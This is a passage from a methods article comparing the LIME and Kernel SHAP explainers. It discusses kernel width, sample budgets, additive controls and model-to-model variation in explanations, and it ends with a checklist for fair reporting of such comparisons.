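The width σ in LIME's weighting sets how quickly copies lose influence with distance. The earlier formula for binned LIME shows how much σ matters for x1·x2. The table assumes ten standard normal variables, 5,000 copies and a row in which x1 and x2 are both in the top quarter of the data. The last column is the effective number of copies, (Σπ)²/Σπ², where π is the weight of a copy.

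| Width | Coefficient of x1 and of x2 | Effective copies |
|---|---|---|
| 2.37 (the software's default) | 0.05 | 4,900 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 2,800 |
| 0.5 | 1.32 | 3 |

Reducing the width from its default to 1 makes the active coefficients six times as large but raises the sampling error only from about 0.03 to about 0.04. LIME should then find both active variables almost every time, instead of often ranking a null variable above one of them. Reducing the width to 0.5 leaves the equivalent of only three copies, too few to fit a regression with eleven unknowns, so the result is useless.

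A comparison that runs LIME only at its default width may therefore underrate it on pure interactions. Trying several widths is fair if the researcher chooses the final one on separate datasets and tunes SHAP just as thoroughly.

### Sample budgets and their defaults

Two programs can run the same method with very different default numbers of samples. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, used Captum, a software library that defaults to 25 samples for Kernel SHAP and 50 for LIME. For a model with 30 variables, the usual SHAP software would default to 2,108 samples for Kernel SHAP.

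On a dataset with 30 variables, the average distance between repeated Kernel SHAP explanations was about 83,000 with 25 samples, 0.45 with 50 and 0.21 with 125. The first figure is probably so large because the regression had fewer data points than unknowns, and so no unique solution. The number of samples needed also varied between networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Müller and colleagues conclude that users should tune this number for each model.

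#### A test on a transparent model

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, tested explainers on a model whose importances can be read directly. The model, an explainable boosting machine, adds up curves for single variables and terms for selected pairs. The researchers trained it on data from a health survey of 442,067 people to identify those who had had a heart attack, then compared the explainers' global importance rankings with the model's own.

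| Explainer, applied to the transparent model | Kendall correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP, 25 samples | 0.724 | 86% |
| Kernel SHAP, 500 samples | 0.870 | 94% |
| LIME, at every budget | about 0.63 | 81% |

The last column is (τ + 1)/2, which assumes no ties. The paper doesn't define a "sample", but it probably means a person whose prediction the explainer scored. Kernel SHAP improved with more samples, so noise caused part of its error. LIME did not improve, so its remaining error must come mostly from its settings or from a difference in definition. The reference may also favour SHAP, because such a model's importances are usually average absolute contributions, which are close to what mean absolute SHAP measures.

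LIME found about six of the true top ten variables. Its top ten had a Jaccard overlap of 0.45 with the true list. If m variables appear in both lists, the combined list has 20 − m members, and m/(20 − m) = 0.45 gives m = 6.2. Bin Tareaf and colleagues describe this as getting roughly half of the ten wrong, which slightly overstates the error. Ten variables picked at random from the 37 in the study's main set would include 2.7 of the true top ten on average.

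### What an additive control can reveal

In *Can local explanation techniques explain linear additive models?*, Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2023) trained simple models without interactions on 40 real datasets. They used each variable's own term in the model, such as its coefficient times its value, as the correct local score. For linear regression, the average Spearman correlation with these scores was 0.885 for LIME and 0.920 for Kernel SHAP. For logistic regression, the averages were only 0.258 and 0.212, respectively.

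That drop is surprising because the study explained the log-odds of the logistic regressions, which are also linear. The reference scores are probably part of the cause. Suppose a column is 1 for rows in a category and 0 for all others, 30% of rows have a 1, and the coefficient is 2. In a row with a 0, the reference score is 2 · 0 = 0, but the exact SHAP score is 2 · (0 − 0.3) = −0.6. Many of the classification datasets have such columns, and Rahnama and colleagues found lower accuracy on datasets with more categorical variables. But this can't explain every failure, because SHAP scored only 0.223 on a spam dataset with no categorical variables, while LIME scored 0.856.

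Rescaling the numerical columns before training changed which method won on logistic regression, although it hardly affected the models' accuracy:

| Scaling | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 0.258 | 0.212 |
| Range from 0 to 1 | 0.165 | 0.239 |
| Centred on the median, scaled by the quartiles | 0.192 | 0.298 |

Scaling moves the zero point, which changes a reference calculated as coefficient times value but not the exact SHAP scores for a linear function, because those measure distance from the mean. On the data with mean 0, the ranking also depended on the measure used, with SHAP slightly ahead of LIME on Euclidean similarity but behind it on Spearman's correlation.

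The number of samples made no difference to SHAP on linear regression, as expected, because Kernel SHAP can recover additive scores from few subsets. For the classifiers, accuracy rose up to 5,000 samples, then fell sharply on two datasets at 7,000. Rahnama and colleagues suggest that more samples enlarge the neighbourhood, but in LIME the kernel width controls the neighbourhood's size, not the number of samples. They chose 5,000 samples for their main results because it gave the highest average accuracy, so those results may be slightly optimistic.

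Without the additive control, a reader could easily have blamed interactions for the poor scores on logistic regression.

### Equally accurate models, different explanations

Even without sampling noise, an explanation depends on what the model learned. Müller and colleagues trained up to 100 neural networks per dataset on the same rows in the same order, changing only the starting weights. They kept networks whose accuracy was within five percentage points of the best, and these gave nearly identical outputs. Yet the LIME and Kernel SHAP explanations of any two such networks ranged from similar to very different. Some of that variation is sampling noise, although the study used 300 samples per explanation to limit it.

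The differences can be larger between kinds of model. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, made 93,510 comparisons between models that predicted the same label, using 24 datasets. In 35.4% of them, the two models' SHAP scores had a Spearman correlation below 0.5. The scores usually agreed between two tree-based models, but often did not between a tree-based and a linear model. However, models that predict the same label may have learned quite different functions, since one can give that label a probability of 0.51 and the other 0.99.

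Thackshanaramana attributes the gap to interactions, which trees can learn and linear models cannot, and argues that more data won't close it. This is plausible for functions with interactions. The paper also claims that the gap disappears if the true function is additive, which seems too strong. The function x1² + x2 has no interaction, but with standard normal inputs a linear model learns almost nothing about x1, while a good tree model assigns x1 substantial importance.

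Hwang and colleagues varied the model's training seed and the explainer's seed separately. The training seed usually caused more variation in the explanations on datasets with fewer than 1,000 rows, and the explainer's seed caused more on datasets with about 45,000.

These studies use real data, so none of them can show which model's ranking is closer to the truth. With synthetic data, the researcher can also run the explainer on the true function, using the same rows, background and output scale. The drop in score from the true function to the fitted model then measures the effect of model error. This error affects some explainers more than others. In Oh's tests, for example, the H-statistic did far worse on neural networks than on the true functions, while k-SII did only slightly worse. A fair report therefore gives both scores for every explainer.

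### A checklist for reporting a comparison

1. Repeat the experiment on new datasets, train a new model on each, and run each explainer with several seeds. Report the variation from each source separately. Explaining a thousand rows of one model doesn't replace training a second model.
2. Give both explainers the same datasets, models and rows, and report the paired differences. Suppose SHAP's precision on five datasets is 0.95, 0.80, 0.60, 0.85 and 0.70, and LIME's is 0.90, 0.70, 0.55, 0.80 and 0.60. SHAP leads by 0.07 on average. The standard error of that lead is 0.012 from the paired differences, but 0.088 if the two lists are treated as unrelated.
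3. Compare the methods at equal numbers of model evaluations as well as at their defaults. With ten variables and 100 background rows, Kernel SHAP evaluates 1,022 subsets on every background row, or about 102,000 inputs per explanation. LIME evaluates 5,000. For Tree SHAP, which doesn't query the model in this way, report the running time.
4. Include an additive control, such as 2·x1 + x2² + x3.
5. Put random scores through the same scoring code, with the same ties and cut-offs, and print the result next to the real methods.
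6. Report each explainer's score on the true function and on the fitted model, along with the model's accuracy and the best accuracy that the noise allows.
7. State the software version, LIME's bins and width, the number of samples, the size and source of the background, and whether the explainers scored probabilities or log-odds. Fix these settings before looking at the test results.
8. Count the runs in which a method failed, returned only zeros or could not separate the top variables, and state how the averages treat them.
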